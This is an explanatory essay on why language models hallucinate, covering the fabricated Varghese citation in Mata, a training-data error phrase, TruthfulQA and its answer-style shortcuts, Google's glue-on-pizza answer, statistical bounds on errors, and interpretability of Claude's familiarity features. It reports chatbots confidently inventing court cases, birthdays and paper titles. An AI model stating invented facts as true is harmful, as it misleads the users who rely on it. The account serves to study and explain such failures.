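*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 27 people as they read AI-written text. Their responses to hallucinated words differed from their responses to other words only when they correctly recognised the hallucination. The recordings showed no sign that readers unconsciously detected the hallucinations they missed. Scalp electrodes can fail to pick up weak signals, and the sample was small, but the result doesn't support relying on a vague feeling that something is wrong.

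LoDuca's review of the *Mata* brief shows that reading for style does little to catch invented cases. He told Castel that he "was basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors, but poor flow and bad grammar are the faults a language model is least likely to produce. Leslie said in her affidavit that her citations had appeared legitimate.

Fluency was only part of the problem. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a decision by its citation. He looked for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it. He told Castel he had thought the case might be unpublished or difficult to access, and that it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case.

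## A meaningless phrase traced back to training text

ChatGPT invented the *Varghese* decision, but some of the falsehoods that models produce were already in their training data. A well-documented example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that has appeared in about two dozen research papers. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique that makes an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across a surface. "Vegetative" describes plant growth, or bacteria that are growing rather than dormant, and no kind of microscopy has that name.

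According to Retraction Watch (2025), a website that reports on flawed research, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in an environmental science paper in 2022 and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud. Magazinov found more papers that used it, most of them with authors from Iran. The publisher Elsevier defended the phrase in one paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

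### Two possible origins

Magazinov suggested that the phrase came from a bad scan. In a 1959 article printed in two columns, the word "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page will join them. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) points to two 1950s articles in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* where this happened.

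The other explanation is a mistranslation from Farsi, in which the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, before any language model was likely to have suggested it. Another publisher, MDPI, issued a correction that changed "vegetative" to "scanning", which fits this explanation.

Both explanations may be right. Snoswell and colleagues think the two errors happened independently, decades apart, and produced the same words by coincidence.

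### Which models complete the phrase

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the 1950s articles to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. In a test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction.

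The researchers then compared what they knew about each model's training data. According to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) in *TruthfulQA*, GPT-2 was trained on WebText, and GPT-3 on a filtered version of Common Crawl and some other sources. Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages, and *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) puts its share of GPT-3's training data at over 80%. Snoswell and colleagues concluded that Common Crawl most likely contained the phrase.

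The phrase was very probably in GPT-3's training data, because a model is unlikely to keep producing such an odd combination by chance. The evidence that it came from Common Crawl is weaker, because GPT-3 was also trained on other sources. GPT-3 was also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more rare text, so the phrase could have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 learning it.

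The researchers could trace the phrase to training data only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*. Companies now rarely publish such details, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 learned the phrase from the old scans or from the recent papers.

It is also uncertain how the phrase got from models into papers. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, and Magazinov suspects that some authors used machine-generated text. But nobody has shown that a particular author got it from a model. Authors who copied an earlier paper or repeated the translation error would have written the same words.

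### Copied errors and new ones

Searching a model's training text can help separate errors it copied from errors it made up. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) ran such searches in *HALoGEN* for models from 2023 and 2024. One test examined packages, which are collections of published code that a program imports by name. Models sometimes import packages that are not in the official Python index. Of 73 nonexistent packages that the model OLMo imported, 28 (38%) had names that appeared in its training data.

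Llama-3-70B had the highest share, at 72% (21 of 29 packages). But OLMo was the only one of the eight models whose developers had disclosed the training data. For the others, the researchers searched public collections the models might have learned from, so the 72% is less reliable than the 38%.

Many of these names were correct where they originally appeared. When the researchers looked at a few examples for each model, they found names of files inside someone's own project, of functions within other packages, and of code in other programming languages. A model that tries to import someone's private file as a public package is misusing accurate text, rather than copying an existing mistake as a model does when it repeats "vegetative electron microscopy".

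Other falsehoods had no apparent source. The researchers asked models to describe famous meetings between people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. They checked 100 invented meetings for each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document. Models can make such errors even when all their training data is true.

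Finding a false statement in the training data is only suggestive evidence of copying, since the model might have produced it anyway. A direct test would require retraining the model without that statement. Failing to find the statement is even weaker evidence that the model didn't learn it from the data, because the data may have implied it in other words. Removing every false statement from the data would not be enough to prevent false answers. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was often in the text that the researchers searched.

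### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

The microscopy phrase is rare, but models can also copy errors that many people make. To measure this, Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the model's training text makes it likely.

One test question was "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The smallest GPT-3 model tested answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. If 60% of the relevant sentences on the web mentioned bad luck, a model would get the lowest training penalty by giving that continuation a probability of 60%. A model that learns the text better will therefore repeat the superstition more often.

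The best model in 2021, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. One person with internet access and about two minutes per question answered 94% truthfully. Larger models generally did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one that was a sixtieth of its size.

The scoring and the choice of questions could both have influenced these results. "No comment" counted as truthful, which favours models that say little, but larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, where they had to answer. Lin and colleagues also dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which lowered its score by design. They did not use GPT-Neo/J to select questions, and it showed the same trend. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models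 did better, so the form of the questions was probably not the problem.

The trend did not last. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the test's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. Even base models seem to improve with size, and post-training raises scores much further. The theory that a better imitator must repeat more misconceptions was therefore too simple. Larger models may be better at recognising when a prompt calls for a factual answer rather than folklore. Their training data may also include the test, which has been public since 2021.

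Critics have also found shortcuts in the test. The original multiple-choice version put one true answer among four or five false ones, some of which were paraphrases of each other, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. The creators responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. They found that models ranked much the same on both versions, which suggests few had used the shortcut.

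The new version has a different weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, including their length and the number of negations and hedging words. Without access to the questions, it identified the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. According to a web summary of the paper, one reason is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which a small language model trained on the answers alone reached 83%.

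Both programs were trained on TruthfulQA answers, so their scores don't show that chatbots use the same clues. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the 314 of 790 pairs with the strongest clues, the ranking of 14 models stayed largely the same. Still, a model that post-training had made more likely to contradict popular claims would score higher whether or not it had learned the facts. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped repeating misconceptions in general.

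### Glue on pizza

A false statement can also reach a model when someone asks a question. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which place AI-written answers above the search results, displayed advice to mix an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Fortune (2024) reported that the advice seemed to come from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier.

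Freethink presents the glue answer as a result of flawed training data, like the microscopy phrase. The answer's match with the Reddit joke can't show whether the model learned the joke in training or found it through search, because developers also train models on Reddit posts. But Google's explanation points to retrieval. In the blog post *AI Overviews*, the company wrote that some answers had featured sarcastic content from discussion forums, and it gave the glue advice as an example. The system searches the web and writes its answer from the pages it finds. If the search had returned a serious recipe, the same model could have given sensible advice.

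The answer accurately summarized the Reddit comment, but the system failed because it treated a joke as advice. This mistake is most likely when few people have written seriously about a question, which Google calls a "data void". For example, hardly anyone discusses how many rocks a person should eat, so the search found a satirical article that a geology software company had republished.

Google can correct a retrieval error without changing the model, by excluding a page or not showing an AI answer for that question. Even so, Fortune reported in June 2024 that the glue advice sometimes still appeared. An error in the weights is harder to remove because the developer has to train the model further or filter its output.

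### Errors that return to the web

When people publish a model's false output, it can enter the training data of later models. Common Crawl does little to prevent this. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), its collection process is almost entirely automated, gives priority to websites that many others link to, and deliberately leaves most filtering to Common Crawl's users. Developers could search for "vegetative electron microscopy" and filter it out, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove articles explaining the mistake.

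Invented material is reaching the web. In June 2026, Techdirt's *hallucinations* page carried a report that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent employees of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, within two months. The following month, Anderson's *Synthetic Species in Practice* (2026) described an AI-generated picture of a mantis submitted to iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings. It was the second such case, and the insect looked more plausible than the first, which had impossible anatomy. Laboratory News' *When seeing is no longer believing* (2026) reports that pictures of imaginary things are also appearing in online science teaching and reference resources.

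These cases don't show that later models have learned the falsehoods. The AI researcher François Chollet told Freethink that the feedback is "definitely a real phenomenon" and will cause more problems as training sets include more AI-written text. The microscopy phrase is only a partial example of this feedback, because it began with a scanner or a translator, and the newer models may have learned it from the original scans. In a clear demonstration, a model would invent an error, and a later model trained on the published text would repeat it without searching the web.

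Feedback does not necessarily make an error more common. Suppose a model gives the bad-luck continuation a probability of 60% and a true one 40%, and the next model learns only from its output. If the first model samples with these probabilities, the superstition stays at 60%. But developers often lower the temperature, which favours likely words. Halving it squares the odds, so the superstition rises to 69% in the first model's output and, at the same temperature, to 84% in the second's. An error that starts at 40% would fall to 31% and then 16%.

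Real training sets also contain new human writing, including corrections, so the changes would be slower and less regular. In the simplified case, feedback strengthens an error only if it is already more likely than the truth. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is rare on the web as a whole, but it was GPT-3.5's most likely continuation of the passages from the 1950s, so feedback could strengthen it there.

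## Invented birthdays and the statistics of rare facts

A language model can give a wrong birthday without having copied it from anywhere. Kalai and colleagues open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a small test from May 2025, in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

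Three chatbots also gave wrong answers when asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), DeepSeek "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Llama "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). None of them searched the web. All three titles suit a researcher in Kalai's field, so a reader who didn't know the real one would have little reason to doubt them.

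Newer models made the same kind of error. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It opens with a test from November 2025, in which three chatbots gave wrong explanations of what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials are not PGGB. Monperrus (2026) used a similar test on a larger scale in *MonperrusBench*, checking what 29 models wrote about his life.

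### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model could avoid them by always outputting "I don't know" or by repeating random passages from error-free training text, but pretraining rewards a model for predicting new text, and both strategies would do that badly. A model that exactly matched the distribution the text came from would also make no errors, but learning that distribution exactly would take far too much data.

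New text mentions people who were not in the training text, so a model has to predict birthdays it has no information about. The best prediction is then an even spread over all 365 dates, which has a training penalty (−log *p*, using natural logarithms) of about 5.9. Putting 90% on one arbitrary date and dividing the rest evenly among the others has an average penalty of about 8.2, because the favoured date is almost always wrong.

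The even spread is a sensible prediction, but a program that writes text by drawing from it will state a false birthday 364 times out of 365. Kalai and Vempala (2023) illustrate the same conflict in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences of this sort about named people will almost always write something false.

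### Using a language model as a classifier

To calculate a minimum error rate, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. They take a set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E, with |V| and |E| as the number of texts in each. The training text comes from a distribution *p* that gives errors no probability. The base model is another distribution, *p̂*, and its error rate is the total probability that it gives to errors:

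err = *p̂*(E)

The judging task is a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts drawn from *p*, and half are errors drawn at random, each with the same chance. A language model can act as a classifier here because it gives every text a probability. If *p̂*(*x*) is above 1/|E|, the text *x* counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model spread everything evenly over the errors. The share of items that this method gets wrong is err_iiv, and the result is

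err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If A is the set of texts above the threshold, then δ = |*p̂*(A) − *p*(A)|, the gap between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in real text. Pretraining tends to shrink this gap.

The proof deals separately with errors above the threshold and valid texts at or below it. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

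Valid texts appear in the test at half their natural frequency, so the share of real text at or below the threshold is twice the share of the test made up of misjudged valid texts. The model's output must contain the same share of this low-probability text, to within δ. Little of it can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one at or below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be errors, and adding the two parts gives the bound.

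Suppose a model writes only statements of the form "this person was born on this date", about 1,000 people whom real text mentions equally often. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, so |V|/|E| is 0.27%. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays. The result depends on what it does about the other 200 people:

| Treatment of the 200 unknown birthdays | err_iiv | δ | Minimum error rate from the bound | Actual error rate |
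|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over all dates | 10% | 0% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| No statements about these people | 10% | 20% | none | 0% |
| One fixed wrong date for each person | 10% | 20% | none | 20% |

With an even spread, each true date for an unknown person has a probability of 1 in 365,000. This is just under the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the method misjudges all 200 true statements, which make up 10% of the test. The bound is then almost exact. A model that never mentions the 200 people makes no errors, but it predicts text about them poorly. The last row shows that a miscalibrated model can still make errors, although the bound no longer guarantees them.

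### Estimating what the training text left out

Nobody can run this test on every birthday on the web, but researchers can estimate how many birthdays are missing from a training set. The method comes from Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. It uses singletons, which are facts that appear exactly once.

Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times: Ana's four times, Ben's three times, and Chloe's, Dev's and Emil's once each. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that it is Chloe's, Dev's or Emil's, in which case the other nine don't include that person's birthday. A new mention from the same source should behave much like the removed one, so the Good-Turing estimate is that 30% of new mentions will be about someone whose birthday is not in the text.

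A calibrated model that matches this pattern will write about such people 30% of the time. It has to guess their birthdays, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong, which gives an error rate of 29.9%.

The errors need not involve Chloe, Dev or Emil, since a model can memorise a date that it has seen once. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated program that memorises every date in its training text, guesses only the others, and has an error rate close to the minimum. Singletons matter because they indicate how much is missing from the training text. The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people, so it is 30% in this example even though three of the five people are singletons.

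The formal result, for any training method, is that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a prompt *c* (364 for a birthday). The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so no pattern links them.
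- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training examples contain only correct answers and "I don't know".
- Users ask the same mixture of questions as the training text contains.

Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when real data violates the last three assumptions. Kalai and Vempala proved a similar bound in 2023, but it didn't cover prompts or "I don't know" answers.

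In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact minimum is lower because of the formula's other terms. For a perfectly calibrated model, it is 18.0% with 100 million training examples and 7.7% with one million. For the ten mentions above, the formula gives a negative number, so it doesn't establish a useful minimum.

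Collecting more text doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate, because it brings in new rare facts along with repeats of old ones. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once no matter how large the collection grows. Developers also delete duplicate documents from training sets, which can turn repeated facts into singletons.

### Why models learn spelling but not birthdays

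Base models rarely misspell words, although they learn spelling from the same text and with the same penalty as birthdays. Spelling follows patterns, and models see many examples of common words. Learning a thousand birthdays does not help a model predict another, because birthdays follow no pattern.

In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare this to sorting photographs of pets. With millions of labelled examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays instead, it could memorise the birthdays in the training set but would still fail on a new photograph, however advanced it was.

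Models can learn a fact that follows no pattern if it appears often enough in their training data. They rarely get Australia's capital wrong, for example, because they have seen it named as Canberra so many times. The singleton rate for capitals is close to zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. It also gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, because a model can learn the rule for telling that 572 is smaller than 120,523.

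The singleton rate doesn't easily explain invented references to publications, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors publicise their work, so a typical paper appears on personal pages, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists, and the singleton rate should be low. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault may lie in how networks store information, since a network is less reliable than a database of the same titles. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum. Court decisions may fit the singleton explanation better, because most are cited much less often. But that would not fully explain *Varghese*, since Schwartz had asked for decisions supporting a particular argument, and none may have existed.

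### Testing the effect of repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which appeared in *PNAS* in February 2026. They used film records that each listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They controlled how often each record appeared and trained bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it, on 10,000 examples at a time. Such a model can join the start of one film's record to the year of another if both are dramas. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and the researchers counted those that matched no real film.

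As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The rate was lower than the singleton share because the models also became less calibrated, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from that share.

Bigram models are a limited guide to modern systems because their short context also causes errors, such as "Rome is in France". Miao and Kearns found that models with longer contexts hallucinated less but showed the same relationship. When they trained existing large language models further on short biographies, fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations.

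They then made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucinations by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. They conclude that developers should reconsider deleting all duplicates. Part of the gain may come from models writing the repeated facts more often, which would not help a user who asks about something else.

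The journal lists the paper's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, presumably Kalai and Vempala. They know the theory very well, but they also had an interest in seeing it confirmed.

Repetition does not explain every error about rare facts. The models that named the wrong colleges for US senators may well have had the right ones in their training data. Such errors are consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate that a model can exceed by failing to learn or recall facts from its training data.

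### Abstaining and looking things up

The theorem applies to calibrated base models, but the DeepSeek-V3 model that Kalai and colleagues questioned had also been through post-training. The theorem explains why its base model would guess, but not why the finished assistant still guessed when told to answer only if it knew. One likely reason is that most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know".

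Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not solve the problem. A base model learns how often writers abstain on each kind of question, but those writers abstained based on their own knowledge, not the model's. An obituary writer has usually checked the date of birth, but a model that imitates obituaries will state a date just as confidently whether or not it has learned the right one.

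An assistant can avoid these errors by abstaining when it lacks the information. This makes it miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, because it no longer writes about birthdays as often as real text does. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues accept that well-aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", which doesn't mean they should be overconfident. The model in the table that left out the 200 unknown people was miscalibrated, but everything it wrote was true.

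Abstaining well doesn't necessarily require a larger model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little Māori has to determine whether its Māori is good enough to answer.

Looking up the answer also helps. Kalai and Vempala note that even a database built only from the training data could reduce errors, because the model would no longer have to recall everything from its weights. But a search can't find an unpublished birthday, so the model then has to abstain.

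### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala write in the introduction to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is unavoidable, though the title may suggest it. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, arguing that no language model can avoid hallucination if people use it as a general problem solver.

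The proof defines hallucination as any disagreement between a model's output and the correct answer, where the correct answers come from a computable function *f*, meaning one that a program could calculate. It uses a diagonal argument, which starts by numbering all the possible models and all the questions. The correct answer to question 1 is then defined as something other than model 1's output, the answer to question 2 as something other than the outputs of models 1 and 2, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about infinitely many questions, whatever its design or training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that developers should aim to reduce hallucination rather than eliminate it.

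The proof defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models, so it doesn't show which real questions a model will get wrong, or how many. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes its practical importance. Errors on infinitely many questions can still be rare. A model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would fail on infinitely many, but people almost never ask questions that long.

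Xu and colleagues define hallucination more broadly than usual, counting "I don't know" as one whenever a correct answer exists. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and point to their database program, which abstains on everything it can't answer. Xu and colleagues' proof that no model can answer everything correctly is compatible with this, because a model can abstain instead of answering incorrectly.

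In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) blame hallucination on the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models. A transformer is a network that relates each token to the others in the context. They argue that it has to continue any text fluently and has no grounding in the world that would rule out impossible continuations. If a prompt says that Aristotle learned from Galileo, a model may explain how, even though it gives the right dates for both men when asked directly. Ackermann and Emanuilov admit that current models are less likely to make this mistake, but they regard such improvements as filters that leave the underlying weakness unchanged.

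They also claim that a transformer has no option to abstain, but this confuses stopping with declining to answer. A model can learn to write "I don't know" as it would any other continuation. GPT-5's results on AbstentionBench show that a transformer can do this, though not yet reliably. The statistical argument applies to any calibrated model, whether or not it is a transformer or writes word by word.

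In May 2026, Das and Srivastava asked in *Innovation* whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define innovation as giving nonzero probability to statements outside the training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, they prove that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. This matches the last row of the birthday table, where a miscalibrated model was still wrong about 200 people. They also prove that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination as long as the model innovates.

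The result depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, where a model that has learned the rules can write a correct sum that nobody has written before. Das and Srivastava also equate being true with appearing in the source. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, anything that Wikipedia does not contain counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

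Das and Srivastava cite a 2024 proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that a program can learn to produce new valid statements from true examples alone, even when it can never work out exactly which statements are valid. According to Kalai and colleagues, related work finds that for many kinds of language such a program must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones. With birthdays, leaving out valid statements is a small loss, because the model can leave out the ones it would have had to guess.

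## How Claude mistakes a familiar name for knowledge

A model needs some internal sign of which facts it would be guessing before it can leave them out. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They found that the model declines to answer questions by default and answers when other internal features suppress that default. A familiar name can suppress it even when the model lacks the fact the user wants.

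### Finding features and changing them

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of Claude's neurons using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Each feature is a pattern of internal activity that appears when the input contains something specific, such as a word or a type of question. The researchers read the passages that activate a feature and label it, for example as "Texas".

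For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered the activity of the others and the score of the next word. They call the result an attribution graph. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

The graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers change the strength of features in Claude and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When they turned the Texas features down and the California features up, Claude answered "Sacramento".

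### From declining to guessing

The researchers first gave Claude plain text to continue, not formatted as a conversation. It completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It had no information about anyone with that name, so it guessed, as base models do with birthdays they don't know. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and wrote that it could not find a definitive record of him.

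Post-training had taught the model to decline such questions. The attribution graphs suggest that it works as follows:

1. The format of a conversation activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model to begin with an apology. This happens whatever the question is.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is famous, such as Michael Jordan's, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features.
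4. Other features then determine the answer. Those for Jordan and for the word "sport" both favour "basketball".

The third step can go wrong because it depends on the name more than on the particular fact. The researchers asked Claude to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, Claude declined to name one.

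Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Weak activity could still be enough to make the model answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "can't answer" features start at 6 and the model declines whenever they stay above 4. Jordan's name lowers them to 0, so the model answers, while Batkin's leaves them at 6, so it declines. If Karpathy's name lowers them to 3, the model will answer whether or not it can recall one of his papers.

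The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly:

| Question | Usual response | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | "Known" features raised | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | "Known answer" features lowered | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
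| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | "Unknown name" features raised | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | "Known answer" features raised | Hallucinates, with a larger effect at higher strengths |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper by others | "Known" features lowered | Eventually declines |

The last row is the best evidence that familiarity caused the error, because lowering the "known" features was enough to stop it. The third row contradicts the simplest account, in which raising the "unknown name" features should have made Claude decline. Most of the changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and large changes can affect a model in ways that normal activity doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

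In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, Anthropic calls such an error a "misfire" and says it can occur when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That doesn't quite fit the Karpathy example, because the model had learned that he works on deep learning, which is why its guess was plausible. It lacked, or failed to recall, the title of one of his papers.

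### What a few prompts can establish

The account is based on questions about four people. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They present these examples as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how often it operates.

The substitute network also doesn't replace the attention layers, so the graphs can't show why Claude attended to one word and not another. The researchers add correction terms wherever the substitute's activity differs from Claude's, but they cannot interpret those terms.

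Other hallucinations may arise differently. When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for court decisions to support his argument, he gave no name that the model could have recognised. Perhaps a familiar subject, such as airline law, can suppress a tendency to decline as a familiar name does, but nobody has traced what happened inside ChatGPT. The study can't show whether the much stronger Claude models of late 2026 have the same circuit.

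### Features for known and unknown names

Evidence from other models makes it more likely that at least the familiarity features are common. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already reported similar features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active for one group but not the other.

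The best features worked for all four kinds of name. In Gemma, the "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

Ferrando and colleagues identified these features in the base model. When they raised the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, the model declined to answer almost all of the 100 questions about each kind of name. Removing that feature's influence from the weights made the model decline much less often. Raising the "known" feature made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

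Pretraining therefore seems to produce the features for familiarity, and post-training then connects them to declining to answer. When a model recalls a fact, parts of the network attend to the name and copy information about it to the place where the answer will begin. Ferrando and colleagues also found that raising the "unknown" feature reduced that attention, even for famous names.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which studied similar features in Polish, cautions that they may also reflect how popular a name is or what it looks like. "Joordan", for example, is an unusual spelling. Spelling can't be the whole explanation, because Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" features were also more active for real songs released after the models' training. Popularity is harder to rule out, since popular names also appear most often in training text.

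### Familiar names without reliable facts

If familiarity and knowledge are separate, a model should be able to have one without the other. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both in four Polish models of different sizes, using famous, obscure and invented names. He recorded how concentrated each model's activity was before it began its answer.

This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and was nearly perfect even for the smallest model. AUROC is the chance that the measure correctly ranks a random pair of one famous and one invented name, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

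The answers were far less reliable. Brzezinka asked each model five times about each of 42 famous athletes and counted an athlete only if all five answers were correct. The totals were 0, 2, 10 and 19, from the smallest model to the largest. The small models often identified the person correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The strict grading also marked some truncated answers wrong, but under more lenient grading the smallest model still got only 6 of 42 and the largest got 33.

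The models also hardly ever used the signal to decline. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, including invented ones, two were refusals and one was hedged. Evidently, not every assistant acquires the default that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

### Models that answer by default

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that some models start from the opposite tendency. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The model declined 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly all the questions about such events named a year. On obscure older facts, it was wrong two-thirds of the time and never declined. Its refusals therefore depended on a clue in the question, such as a recent date, rather than on whether it had the answer.

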